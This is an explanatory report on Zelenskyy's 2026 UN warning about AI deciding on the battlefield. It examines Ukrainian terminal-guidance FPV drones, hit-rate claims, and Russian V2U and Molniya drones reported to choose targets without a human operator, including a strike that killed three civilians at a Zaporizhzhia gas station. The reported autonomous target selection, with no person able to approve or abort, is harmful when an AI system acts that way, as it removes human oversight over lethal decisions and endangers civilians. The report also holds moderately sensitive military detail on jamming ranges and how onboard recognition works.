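# Zelenskyy's warning that AI could make battlefield decisions from 2027

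## What Zelenskyy said, and what it means for AI to decide

On 23 September 2026, Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence might begin to decide what happens on the battlefield as early as 2027. His warning carries some weight because Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, and both armies already use AI in some of their weapons. But he did not say which decisions he meant. "AI decides" could describe a drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres of its flight, or a computer system that in practice chooses where a brigade attacks that day.

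### The speech of 23 September 2026

Zelenskyy was speaking in the general debate of the UN General Assembly's 81st session, where heads of state give speeches each September. Most of his speech was about Russia. He asked for sanctions, limits on trade with Moscow and joint weapons production, and he called Vladimir Putin "patient zero" of a spreading war. The opening summary of the President of Ukraine's *Putin Is “Patient Zero”*, the presidency's own account of the day, covers Russia but doesn't mention AI. The UN news service's report, published by Global Issues as *Zelenskyy urges stronger pressure on Russia* (2026), gave the AI warning one paragraph near the end. Bellini's *Zelenskyy urges world leaders to cut off Russia's money and war machine* (2026) reports that Russian drones were striking Kyiv as he took the stage.

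The fullest text of the AI passage, translated here from Ukrainian, is in *Зеленський*, a report that the Kyiv outlet Дзеркало тижня (Mirror Weekly) published the same evening. Zelenskyy ranked the threat from new weapons technology alongside the security of energy, infrastructure and food. He said the world could slow the development of lethal weapons, which had continued throughout the war and become a global danger. He wanted to slow it "before we reach the next stage", because as early as next year "there is a real possibility that artificial intelligence, and not only people" will begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. He added, "And we need peace before we reach that line."

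Zelenskyy also said that nothing in war works as it did in 2022 except people's courage, and that nobody knows whether courage will keep working. He added that AI's promoters say it is mostly digital today but will one day shape matter. When that happens, he concluded, "we had better be at peace".

Zelenskyy wanted to slow the development of lethal weapons in general, and AI was his reason for urgency. *Зеленський*, from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, reports the same appeal for world leaders to deliberately slow the development of weapons and technologies that exist to harm people.

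These are translations, so an argument should rest on a single word only if several versions agree on it. They agree on the main points. Both Ukrainian outlets have "not only people", as do Skai.gr's *Ζελένσκι στον ΟΗΕ* (2026), in Greek, and *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine*, in French, on the technology site Developpez.com. They differ slightly on how likely this is, since the Ukrainian *ймовірність* can mean "likelihood" as well as "possibility", while the French has the weaker *réelle possibilité*. They also differ on what AI would decide. RBC-Ukraine has AI starting to "take decisions on the battlefield", while Mirror Weekly and the Greek report have it deciding what happens there. The second claim is stronger, since few people would say that a drone decides what happens on the battlefield when it takes the decision to pick one truck.

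Many English-speaking readers will know the warning in a stronger form, reported in October. On 29 October, five weeks after the speech, the American public radio network NPR ran *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), which reported Zelenskyy's warning that AI "could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as next year". NPR linked the word "warned" to the UN's page for Ukraine's address to the 81st session, so it was referring to the September speech. Ukrainian media had already been debating the warning. On 7 October, РБК-Україна's *Рік до війни без людей?* ("A year until war without people?") collected experts' views.

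"Lead" is NPR's verb. If AI leads decisions, people follow. Zelenskyy's sentence has AI joining people in deciding, and only beginning to.

Other outlets did the same as NPR. On the evening of the speech, Главком's *Зеленський заявив, що війну треба завершити до втручання штучного інтелекту* (2026) summarized the warning as AI making decisions "independently". RBC-Ukraine's opening line uses the same adverb, which appears in none of the sentences quoted in the Ukrainian reports. By the next morning, Лютіков (2026), in *Нам потрібен мир*, had summarized the warning as AI autonomously running combat operations. The French headline described AI making life-or-death decisions. None of these readings is unreasonable, but each writer chose one meaning of "decide" without saying so and attributed it to Zelenskyy, who had left the meaning open.

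### What changed since his speech of 2025

Zelenskyy had raised the same subject in the same hall a year earlier, on 24 September 2025. The official English text, the President of Ukraine's *Speech by the President During the General Debate* (2025), is much more concrete about the machines. He said the drones then emptying whole stretches of the front were simple, mass-produced "and without AI – yet". Companies were already working on drones to shoot down other drones, he said, and it was "only a matter of time – not much" before drones would fight each other, attack critical infrastructure and target people "all by themselves, fully autonomous, and no human involved", except for the few people who control the AI systems.

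In 2025, Zelenskyy asked for global rules on how AI may be used in weapons. He said they were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and that acting a few years later might be too late.

In his 2025 speech, Zelenskyy described what the machines would do but gave no date. In 2026 he named 2027, which begins exactly a hundred days after the speech, but did not mention drones fighting drones. He also made a weaker claim, moving from no human involved to not only people. He had asked for rules in 2025, but in the 2026 passage he asked for a slowdown and for peace first.

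Zelenskyy gave no details in the 2026 passage that would let a listener check his claim. He named no weapon, unit or type of decision, and did not explain why the change should come in 2027 rather than 2026 or 2030. Mirror Weekly's editors wrote under their headline that he had stressed the threat of autonomous weapons already being tested against Ukrainians, but he does not say this in the sentences they quote. Reports of such Russian weapons need to be judged on their own evidence.

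In both years Zelenskyy used AI as an argument for ending the war soon and on terms that stop Russia. In 2025 he said that stopping the war, and the arms race with it, would cost less than building underground kindergartens later. That aim gave him a strong reason to choose the nearest plausible date for his forecast. But his government sees more military AI in daily use than almost any other, and he may well have been drawing on briefings that he could not cite publicly. It is sensible to treat the forecast as a claim worth testing, but not as an intelligence estimate.

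### The war and its cheap drones

The speech fell on day 1,673 of the full-scale war, by Главком's count. Russia was still trying to take the whole of the Donetsk region in the east, and Zelenskyy put Russian losses at nearly 249,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded in the first eight months of 2026. That figure comes from one of the warring sides, but it gives an idea of the scale.

Russia and Ukraine now do much of their fighting with two kinds of drone. Near the front, crews fly FPV ("first-person view") drones, small and cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. They often carry an explosive and are usually used for only one attack. Both countries also send larger drones against cities, power stations and refineries far behind the front. Russia's best-known type is the Shahed, an Iranian design. Zelenskyy told the Assembly that Russia had launched tens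 of thousands of attack drones since the start of the year, some of them now with jet engines.

Drones matter mostly because they are cheap. Zelenskyy said in 2025 that only the strongest countries could once use them, because they were expensive and complex. Now an army can afford to use one against a single vehicle or soldier, and can do so all day. This has created what he called "dead zones", belts dozens of kilometres deep where no vehicle can move. Each side tries to supply its troops across such a belt while the other watches from the air.

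The weak point is the radio link. An FPV pilot needs a live picture from the drone and a way to send commands back, and both sides jam those signals with radio noise. Jammers sit on trucks, on tanks and in trenches, so the interference tends to be worst where the drone has to go. Even without a jammer, the picture often breaks up in the last seconds, when the drone drops behind trees or a rise in the ground. Some crews get round this by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. The other way is to put a small computer on board that can finish the flight alone.

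This is the practical reason for the move towards automation. Engineers who want a drone to survive jamming have to automate whichever steps depend on the link to the pilot. At first that is only the steering at the end, but if the jammed belt gets wider, it may come to include the moment when somebody has to look at the target and approve the strike. The demand for pilots is another reason to automate, since one pilot can fly only one FPV drone at a time. AI software has also spread well beyond drones. *«Добре, що є штучний інтелект». Як технології допомагають ЗСУ на полі бою* (Кузаков, 2026), a Radio Svoboda report, lists missiles and command systems among the AI weaponry that both armies use.

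### The steps of an attack, and the people in them

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from spotting a target to checking the damage. Armies divide it up differently, but six steps are enough here. In this example, a Russian truck is carrying shells along a dirt road ten kilometres behind the front, and a Ukrainian crew has one reconnaissance drone, a few FPV drones and no AI.

1. **Find.** The operator of the reconnaissance drone notices dust moving along the road.
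2. **Identify.** The operator zooms in. It is a military truck, heavily loaded and heading for the front, and not a farmer's lorry or an ambulance.
3. **Choose.** The crew has also seen a parked van and has only three FPV drones left. It picks the truck.
4. **Approve.** The crew's commander allows the attack, perhaps after a call to headquarters. This is where someone takes responsibility.
5. **Strike.** The pilot flies an FPV drone into the truck.
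6. **Assess.** The reconnaissance drone stays overhead, and the crew watches whether the truck burns or needs a second hit.

People make all the judgements here, but not always in separate steps. In a small crew, the pilot may identify a target, choose it and approve the strike with one movement of the thumb, without pausing or involving a second person. So when a manufacturer or a ministry promises that a human approves every strike, that approval may not be a separate decision.

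Debates about military AI sort systems by where the person stands in relation to this chain, which they picture as a loop:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon does not attack until a person has approved that attack.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** once somebody has launched the weapon, no person has any further part in what it attacks.

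The labels depend at least as much on the circumstances as on the machine. A supervisor on the loop needs a working link and enough time to react. If a jammer cuts the link, nobody can stop the drone, even though its software hasn't changed. If the signal dies after a pilot has picked a truck and the drone has locked on, the pilot can no longer call off the strike. But a person did approve that attack on that truck, so the human was in the loop where it counts most.

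A person in the loop can also have very little influence over the decisions. A commander who has four seconds for each of sixty suggestions and accepts them all has formally approved every one, but with little time to assess any of them.

### Three readings of the forecast

With the chain laid out, "AI begins to decide" can mean at least three things. The truck will do for all of them.

**Terminal guidance.** The pilot flies towards the road as before, sees the truck and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then keeps the truck in the middle of the picture and steers, so the jammer on the truck's roof makes no difference. The software makes many steering decisions (left a little, down a little, faster) but does not decide what to attack. If it loses the truck behind a barn and follows a tractor on the other side instead, that is a serious error in carrying out a human's choice of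 target.

**Autonomous target selection.** Now the crew sees no truck. It sends a drone to a ten-kilometre stretch of road, set to attack military vehicles. The drone searches the road, compares its camera images with patterns from its training, selects a truck and dives at it. A person chose the road, the hour and the class of target, but nobody chose or approved this particular truck. If the crew got the road or the class wrong, nobody is there to notice the mistake. Diplomats would call this an autonomous weapon system, although states' definitions of the term differ.

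**Machine-led command.** Here the decision comes before any drone takes off. Software collects video, radio intercepts and reports from a whole sector and finds the truck among two hundred other possible targets. It calculates that the battery the truck supplies will run short of shells by evening, so it puts the truck at the top of the list and proposes which crew should attack. An officer accepts, and a pilot may then fly an ordinary drone into the truck by hand. Humans fully control every weapon, but the software has decided which targets matter and who attacks them.

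| Step | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection | Machine-led command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew | Drone, inside an area the crew set | Software, from many units' data |
| Identify | Pilot | Drone | Software, perhaps with an analyst's check |
| Choose | Pilot | Drone | Software ranks, officer accepts |
| Approve | Pilot or commander | Nobody, for this particular truck | Officer, possibly in seconds |
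| Strike | Drone, over the last stretch | Drone | Pilot or drone |
| Assess | Crew | Crew, if another drone can see | Software updates its list |

Evidence for one of these readings is not evidence for the others, because they are not successive stages leading to machine-led command. An army could have software running its target lists but no weapon that picks its own targets, or it could have thousands of self-targeting drones under officers who plan with paper maps.

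The dangers differ as well. *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), quotes a warning by the UN's disarmament research institute that an AI system may respond unpredictably to a situation missing from its training data, and that biased algorithms might mistake civilians for combatants. With terminal guidance, a pilot has at least looked at the target first, whereas autonomous target selection relies on the recognition software alone. The UN's disarmament office worries about "flash wars", in which algorithms escalate a crisis before people can step in. One drone attacking one truck is unlikely to cause that, but software directing the forces on both sides of a front might.

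Zelenskyy probably did not mean terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself to a target its pilot has selected. He spoke of a "next stage", but dozens of Ukrainian units already use drones of this type, and NPR's reporter watched a test of one.

The choice between the other two is harder. In his 2025 speech, Zelenskyy talked about drones targeting people by themselves, which points to autonomous target selection, and he probably had much the same thing in mind a year later. But "what happens on the battlefield" is a broad way to describe a drone choosing a truck, and it suits command software better.

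If he did mean command, his prediction was earlier and went further than that of Danylo Tsvok, Ukraine's defence AI chief. Tsvok told Reuters in June 2026 that the advantage would go to the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). He expected this "war of operating systems" with Russia in the next three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, according to The Jerusalem Post's article of the same title. Somebody would still have to accept the solutions these systems propose.

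The two dates are compatible, because Zelenskyy said only that AI would begin to decide, and something that arrives in full in 2030 may well begin in 2027. But a "real possibility" that something will "begin" is very hard to disprove. On one reading, a single drone choosing a single truck in December 2027 would be enough to fulfil it. Even if nothing like that happened all year, the dated claim would not be refuted, since he called it only a possibility. A more useful test is whether machines regularly make a given decision in combat, with no person who could realistically have decided otherwise.

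## A Ukrainian drone that steers itself to a target its pilot chose

The drone that NPR's reporter saw tested in October 2026 is the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. It combines an ordinary ten-inch FPV drone with the TFL-1, a small camera and computer that can fly the last part of an attack without the pilot. Its maker, The Fourth Law, is a Kyiv company that the computer scientist Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in 2023. He had earlier co-founded Petcube, which sells pet cameras. By early December 2026 The Fourth Law had merged with his other defence firm, Odd Systems, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію*.

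### One flight, in order

NPR's test took place in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot with the call sign Professor took off and steered with a control stick, as he would any FPV drone. An employee was driving a car along a dirt road. Professor found the car on his monitor, selected it and saw a red flash. "That means it has locked," said Stab, who heads the test team. Professor let go of the stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

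Kateryna Bondar describes an earlier demonstration in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The pilot's video was analogue and of poor quality, with part of the picture enlarged. Once he had a moving truck inside the enlarged area, he flipped a single switch. A red square closed around the truck and the software took over. According to RBC-Ukraine, the module shows green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting and blue for a mode meant for armoured vehicles.

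The Fourth Law says its software flies the drone for up to the last 500 metres. In April, the drone news site DroneXL (2026) noted that The New York Times had put the distance at roughly 400 yards, or about 370 metres. At 100 km/h, a plausible speed for a drone like this, 500 metres takes 18 seconds.

The pilot needs a working radio link to step in during those seconds. A reporter for WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, watched an earlier test in which the drone locked onto an old Lada and the operator took back control just before impact. In combat the link may be gone by then. If jamming has cut it completely, the drone keeps going until it hits the target, according to InternetUA's *Лупиніс-10 отримав кодифікацію НАТО* (2026), which relays the maker's description.

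### What the onboard computer does

According to CSIS, after the pilot hands over control, one program tracks the target from one camera image to the next and another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the drone gets closer.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. To teach it to recognize tanks, developers show it many pictures in which people have already marked the tanks, rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like. A training program adjusts the numbers until the network's marks match the people's. The Fourth Law trained its network on hours of combat footage. Stab told NPR that the network recognizes vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. *Понад 70 систем із ШІ*, published by ZN.UA in August 2026, reports that Ukrainian developers can also get checked and sorted military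 data from the Brave1 Dataroom, a protected government service.

On the drone, the trained network takes in a picture and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a score for how well the object matches that label. DroneXL reports that the company built on YOLO ("you only look once"), an open-source family of recognition programs. The network processes the whole picture in one pass, where older methods examined it piece by piece, so it is fast enough for a small, cheap computer.

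If there are three trucks on the road, the recognition network will box all three in every picture, so the drone also needs tracking software to follow the one the pilot chose. The software compares each new picture with the last and looks for the object whose position, movement and appearance best match the chosen truck's. It then steers the drone to keep that object where it should be in the picture.

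Many simpler systems only track the patch of the image that the pilot marked, whatever it shows. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, from July 2025, compares them to a camera's autofocus. This tracking works until the patch changes, which happens fast in an attack because a truck that began as a small smudge fills the screen a few seconds later. A system that also recognizes trucks has a better chance of telling the truck from the hedge behind it.

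Azhnyuk told NPR that this AI is "very different" from the kind that runs in data centres and powers Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Chatbots use large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can follow instructions in plain language and handle situations that nobody listed in advance. The drone's network can only search a picture for objects on a short list. It can't take account of wounded men in the back of the truck unless they show in the picture and somebody has trained it to recognise the difference. The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, similarly said in June 2025 that both armies' drone software performs tasks it was trained for, but that a person still has to identify the target and retrain the model for new surroundings.

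Ukrainian firms keep these models small on purpose. According to CSIS, a small model trained on a small, well-chosen set of images runs on a cheap chip, and developers can retrain it quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. So rapid progress in chatbots is weak evidence of how well this drone can tell a truck from a tractor.

### Why the link fails near the target

CSIS found that Russian units protect valuable vehicles and positions with portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres. An FPV pilot can therefore fly for kilometres with a good picture and then lose it for the last ten seconds, when he most needs to steer. A drone that locks on at 500 metres does so before it enters the jammed zone, and then needs only its camera, which radio noise doesn't affect. A drone that locks on at 370 metres, the Times's figure, has only a thin margin.

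Enemy jammers and rough ground can disrupt the link, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones too, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time of the study. The signal also lags by two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has already left. Onboard software avoids this radio delay.

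A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but the drone has to carry the cable and can snag it. Software has the added advantage of making the drone easier to fly. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such software in half an hour to a day.

If jammers reach well beyond 500 metres, the pilot loses the picture before he can choose a target, and terminal guidance is no help. Either the pilot must lock on from further away, or the drone must choose the target itself. CSIS reports that recognition ranges had already grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. But a truck two kilometres away is a few blurred pixels on an analogue screen, so a pilot who picks it at that distance knows less about it.

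### How often it hits

Bondar's study has the most widely quoted figures. Front-line operators told her that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. She estimates that autonomous navigation, including over the last stretch to the target, raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

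These numbers come from interviews, not trials. Bondar writes that several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed the numbers were correct. This makes them somewhat more credible, but some of those companies sell the systems.

If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. At 15 percent that is 6.7 drones, and at 75 percent it is 1.3. A commander who wants to be nearly sure of stopping one particular truck needs more:

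| Chance that one drone hits | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (ordinary pilot) | 6.7 | 19 |
| 40% (skilled pilot) | 2.5 | 6 |
| 75% (with guidance) | 1.3 | 3 |

The averages fit the accounts of CSIS's interviewees, who described one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The last column assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, a jammer that defeats the first piloted drone will probably defeat the next six as well, so guidance may have a larger advantage against a jammed target than the table shows.

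The study also says that guidance makes a strike "three to four times" more likely to succeed. That fits only the top of its starting range, since going from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent is a factor of 3.5 to 4, while going from 10 percent is a factor of seven or eight. For a skilled pilot the gain is much smaller, a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the software's effect is therefore to let an average pilot hit at least as often as a very good one does without it.

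The newest figures, from July 2026, come from the manufacturer, The Fourth Law, which had just received a NATO stock number for a night version of the drone with a thermal camera. According to InternetUA, the company gave an accuracy of over 70 percent and said that guidance makes FPV drones two to four times as effective for about 10 percent more money. The stock number is an entry in a supply catalogue and doesn't confirm these figures. Azhnyuk had already given the same effectiveness and cost figures in Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*, from September 2025. Another company release, which Litnarovych reported for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, gave figures of two to five times the effectiveness for 10 to 20 percent more money.

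If guided drones hit 70 percent of the time and that is two to four times better than before, unguided drones hit 18 to 35 percent of the time. This is above the 10 to 15 percent that operators gave Bondar. The company may be comparing its guided drones with unguided ones flown by better pilots, or counting differently.

The hit rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that crashes on take-off or runs out of battery while looking for a target. If three in ten drones never get near a target, only 70 percent of those launched can hit, even with perfect guidance. A rate of 70 to 80 percent looks more like the share of locked-on drones that hit than the share of all drones sent. InternetUA's report doesn't say which the company means, or how many flights it counted.

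Ukraine's army could probably work out the guidance system's hit rate. It rewards units for confirmed hits with points that they can spend on equipment. Scroll.media reports that a target destroyed with the guidance system earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias, so someone is recording guided hits. Calculating a hit rate would also require a count of guided launches, and the bonus gives crews a reason to credit the software whenever they can.

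Guidance would justify its cost even at the low end of the company's claim. The night version sells for 48,000 hryvnias on the state's online weapons market, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, so without guidance it would cost about 43,600. At Bondar's hit rates, the drones needed for one hit cost about 291,000 hryvnias without guidance (15 percent) and 64,000 with it (75 percent). If guidance only doubled the hit rate, from 35 to 70 percent, the cost per hit would fall from about 125,000 to 69,000.

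Azhnyuk made a far bigger claim to NPR, saying AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". That can't refer to hit rates, because a crew that hits with 15 percent of its drones would reach a perfect record after improving 6.7 times. Even with a perfect record, its pilot would have to fly about 1,500 drones at once to become 10,000 times as effective. Azhnyuk was talking about what happens when one side's technology is far ahead of the other's, and perhaps he had a distant future in mind. His own sales figure of two to four times is a better description of the drone his company sells. Guidance probably at least doubles an ordinary crew's hit rate, but the claim of a fivefold improvement is based on interviews.

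### Misses and wrong targets

Both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and fake guns. Bondar's study lists decoys among the main problems for target recognition, but it also says that AI can pick up small differences that people miss. Each claim can be true for a while, because each side changes its decoys and the other then retrains its software. With terminal guidance, the pilot usually makes the first mistake. If he selects a decoy, the guidance steers the drone into it as designed.

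Fog, rain and snow hide the target from the camera as well as from the pilot. Darkness does too, which is why the company released the version with a thermal camera. Towns are hard because many objects of similar shape are close together.

The software can also lose the lock and follow the wrong vehicle. A pilot with a working link can correct this, but the software is most useful when there is no link, and then nobody sees the error until someone sends another drone to check.

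A hit also may not destroy the target. CSIS's interviewees expected guided drones to land within a "reasonable" radius. That is accurate enough to hit a tank, but not to target the thin armour at the back. Manufacturers described a rival system, the VGI-9, to CSIS as one of the most widely used. It lets the pilot adjust the aim in the last moments if he still has a signal.

The test targets show another weakness. NPR saw the drone lock onto a worn-out car, and WhoWhatWhy saw it lock onto a Lada. Both were civilian cars, and the software followed them as intended. Soldiers on both sides drive such cars, so a useful system has to be able to track them. But the label "vehicle" describes only a shape, so in a real attack the pilot alone must judge whether a car is carrying soldiers or a family.

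### The company's road map

The Fourth Law has published the steps by which it hopes to need the pilot less. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) lists five:

1. Terminal guidance.
2. Terminal guidance for bombing, where the drone drops its explosive and can come home.
3. Target detection and engagement.
4. Navigation without GPS.
5. Autonomous take-off and landing.

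Swarms and fully autonomous interceptors would come after that.

Only the third of these steps would change who picks the target. The other four concern flying or dropping a bomb. Company representatives told CSIS in early 2025 that once they had combined the first three technologies, they hoped a pilot would only need to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. The drone would find its target there, which would be autonomous target selection, then bomb it and return in complete radio silence.

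The hardware for a drone that chooses its own target may not look very different. The network already recognizes vehicles, and Azhnyuk told NPR that the same simple tools can let a drone "choose a target autonomously". Besides choosing the target, the pilot filters out the network's mistakes, so nobody notices how many it makes. Suppose the camera supplies 20 pictures a second, or 12,000 in a ten-minute search. If the network mistakes something harmless for a military vehicle in one picture out of 10,000, it will produce about one false target per flight. This is only a rough guide, because errors in real video come in clusters. A pilot would ignore the false target, but a drone choosing for itself might attack it.

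Progress has been slower than Azhnyuk predicted. In July 2025 he told the Kyiv Independent to expect individual demonstrations of full autonomy by the end of that year. The company has since developed a bombing module, the TFL-2, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's arms industry, reports that a TFL-1 drone made its first successful strike on a boat in 2025. But the two drones the company put into the state catalogue in July 2026, the night Lupynis and the Kolibri 10 Advance, were still at the first step. The Kolibri is made by TAF Industries, one of the country's biggest FPV makers. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reported that it carries the same TFL-1 module. In an article on the Kolibri that month, DroneXL explained that a human picks every target at "Level 1".

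Azhnyuk also expected in September 2025 that most front-line drones would have this kind of guidance within six to nine months, or by June 2026. In August ZN.UA still described AI on every front-line drone as something the defence ministry wanted. CSIS counted only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly two million in Ukraine's orders for 2024.

The Lupynis-10-TFL-1 therefore meets only the first of the three readings of Zelenskyy's forecast, terminal guidance. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Jack, who calls this kind of guidance "task-level autonomy".

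## Russian drones reported to search for their own targets

In July 2026, The Fourth Law's drones still needed a pilot to pick the target. Ukraine says Russia had already been flying the V2U, a drone that can pick its own target, for more than a year. The V2U is a small propeller aircraft that its crew launches from a catapult and that explodes on impact.

### What Ukraine found inside the V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published its findings on the V2U drone on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), by the analyst John Hardie, gives the fullest early account. HUR first spotted the drone in September 2024 at a military event in Kazan, Russia. Its first known combat use was in February 2025 in Ukraine's Sumy region. It is unclear which company developed it. In mid-May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov,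 a Ukrainian expert who inspects recovered drones and posts under the name Flash, said Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

The V2U has a wingspan of 1.2 metres and cruises at 60 km/h for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. That gives the electric version a range of about 60 km. A petrol version can reportedly fly at least 100 km. The warhead weighs about three kilograms.

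Inside, HUR found a good camera, a laser rangefinder pointing at the ground, a 128-gigabyte drive, and a router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider. The computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for running neural networks. The drone had only one satellite navigation receiver. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet LIGA.net, HUR took this to mean that the Russians had probably given up on satellite navigation because Ukraine jams it.

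The V2U seems to navigate by comparing its camera's view with pictures of the terrain along its route, which the crew loads before launch. The best match gives the drone's position. The rangefinder measures height and may also let the drone check the shape of the ground against a map. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), an investigation by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN, points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching pictures of terrain in the 1980s. A drone can navigate this way without choosing its own target.

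HUR went much further in its claim about targets, saying that the V2U's key feature is its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets", as quoted by Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. But the V2U's entry in HUR's own database of weapon parts is worded more cautiously, as "automatic targeting possible", according to SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on Nvidia, Sony, Intel components*.

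A day after HUR's release, Sam Cranny-Evans wrote in Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* that nobody knew what the Russians had trained the drone to attack. He said armoured vehicles and howitzers are easy to recognize because they look like little else on the ground, but a civilian car carrying soldiers would be hard to identify on camera unless the footage showed men in uniform getting in.

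The SIM card was another reason for doubt because it gave the drone a two-way link over the mobile network. HUR said an operator could use that link to fly the V2U manually, like an FPV drone. So in June 2025, the parts were consistent with either a drone that chose its own targets or one that a person flew.

### An attack on a village, and a missing modem

The incident analysts cite most often took place in May 2025. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, and then dived. He said they had apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, and selected them as targets.

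Kateryna Bondar's 2026 CSIS paper, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, treats this as evidence that the drones chose their targets. Bondar writes that they left a planned mission after detecting the vehicles and people, but she doesn't explain how anyone in Ukraine knew the plan. She also reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems. The ones that attacked in May probably had them too, so a Russian operator could have seen the parked cars on a screen and ordered the attack.

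Hardie was more cautious, writing that if the targets were civilian and the drones did pick them, the software may not yet reliably tell military targets from civilian ones. Alternatively, he wrote, the Russians may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as acceptable targets because Ukrainian troops use them.

Much better evidence came from V2Us intercepted in October and November 2025, which CSIS reports had no modem or other means of outside communication. Operators could not receive pictures from these drones or send them commands, so nobody could approve a target or call off an attack during flight. In June, the Institute for the Study of War had written that such drones generally needed some communication with an operator.

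Flying without a link doesn't show that a drone searches for its own targets, because its crew may have entered a destination before launch, as with a simple cruise missile. But the V2U's software suggests that it does more. According to CSIS, the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, an older member of the family of recognition programs that The Fourth Law built on.

RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026) quotes a September 2026 interview in which Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Zelenskyy, described data from downed Russian drones. Most of it was encrypted, but in the parts he could open he saw the names of objects the network works with, such as tank, car, railway and locomotive. He thought a crew could now send out a drone with a general order to find a railway, follow it until a train appears and hit the locomotive. He also said Russian systems can recognize a soldier by the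 weapon in his hands.

He also said that the V2U's drive had grown from 128 gigabytes to two, three and sometimes four terabytes, and concluded that the neural networks on board were growing. That is doubtful, because a YOLOv5 network takes up less than one gigabyte. The extra space more likely holds terrain pictures or recorded video. A strike drone destroys its recordings when it explodes, but CSIS describes a reconnaissance version of the V2U that lands by parachute, and its footage could help train the next network.

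### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

By 2026 Russia was apparently putting similar equipment into a much cheaper aircraft, the Molniya, which is made of foam and plywood. The first version reportedly cost about $300. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. The ordinary Molniya has only the simpler kind of terminal guidance, which tracks a patch of the image without recognizing what it shows.

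On 1 July 2026, Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* relayed a post in which Beskrestnov said a Molniya drone with no pilot had attacked a Ukrainian site. Five days later, Molniyas attacked a gas station in the south-eastern city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and that it then chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Bondar told him it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

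Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports several findings that support the officials' case. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals, so nobody was watching live video from them by radio. Each drone that investigators examined contained a Jetson Orin. The one in the fatal drone was unencrypted, and officials said they could read its terrain pictures and the code showing which objects it had learned to attack.

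Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other Molniyas that had come down largely intact, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people doesn't appear in the article. Readers have only the officials' word for what the code contains. The drone's "most likely" target is also a guess, because the drone never reached it.

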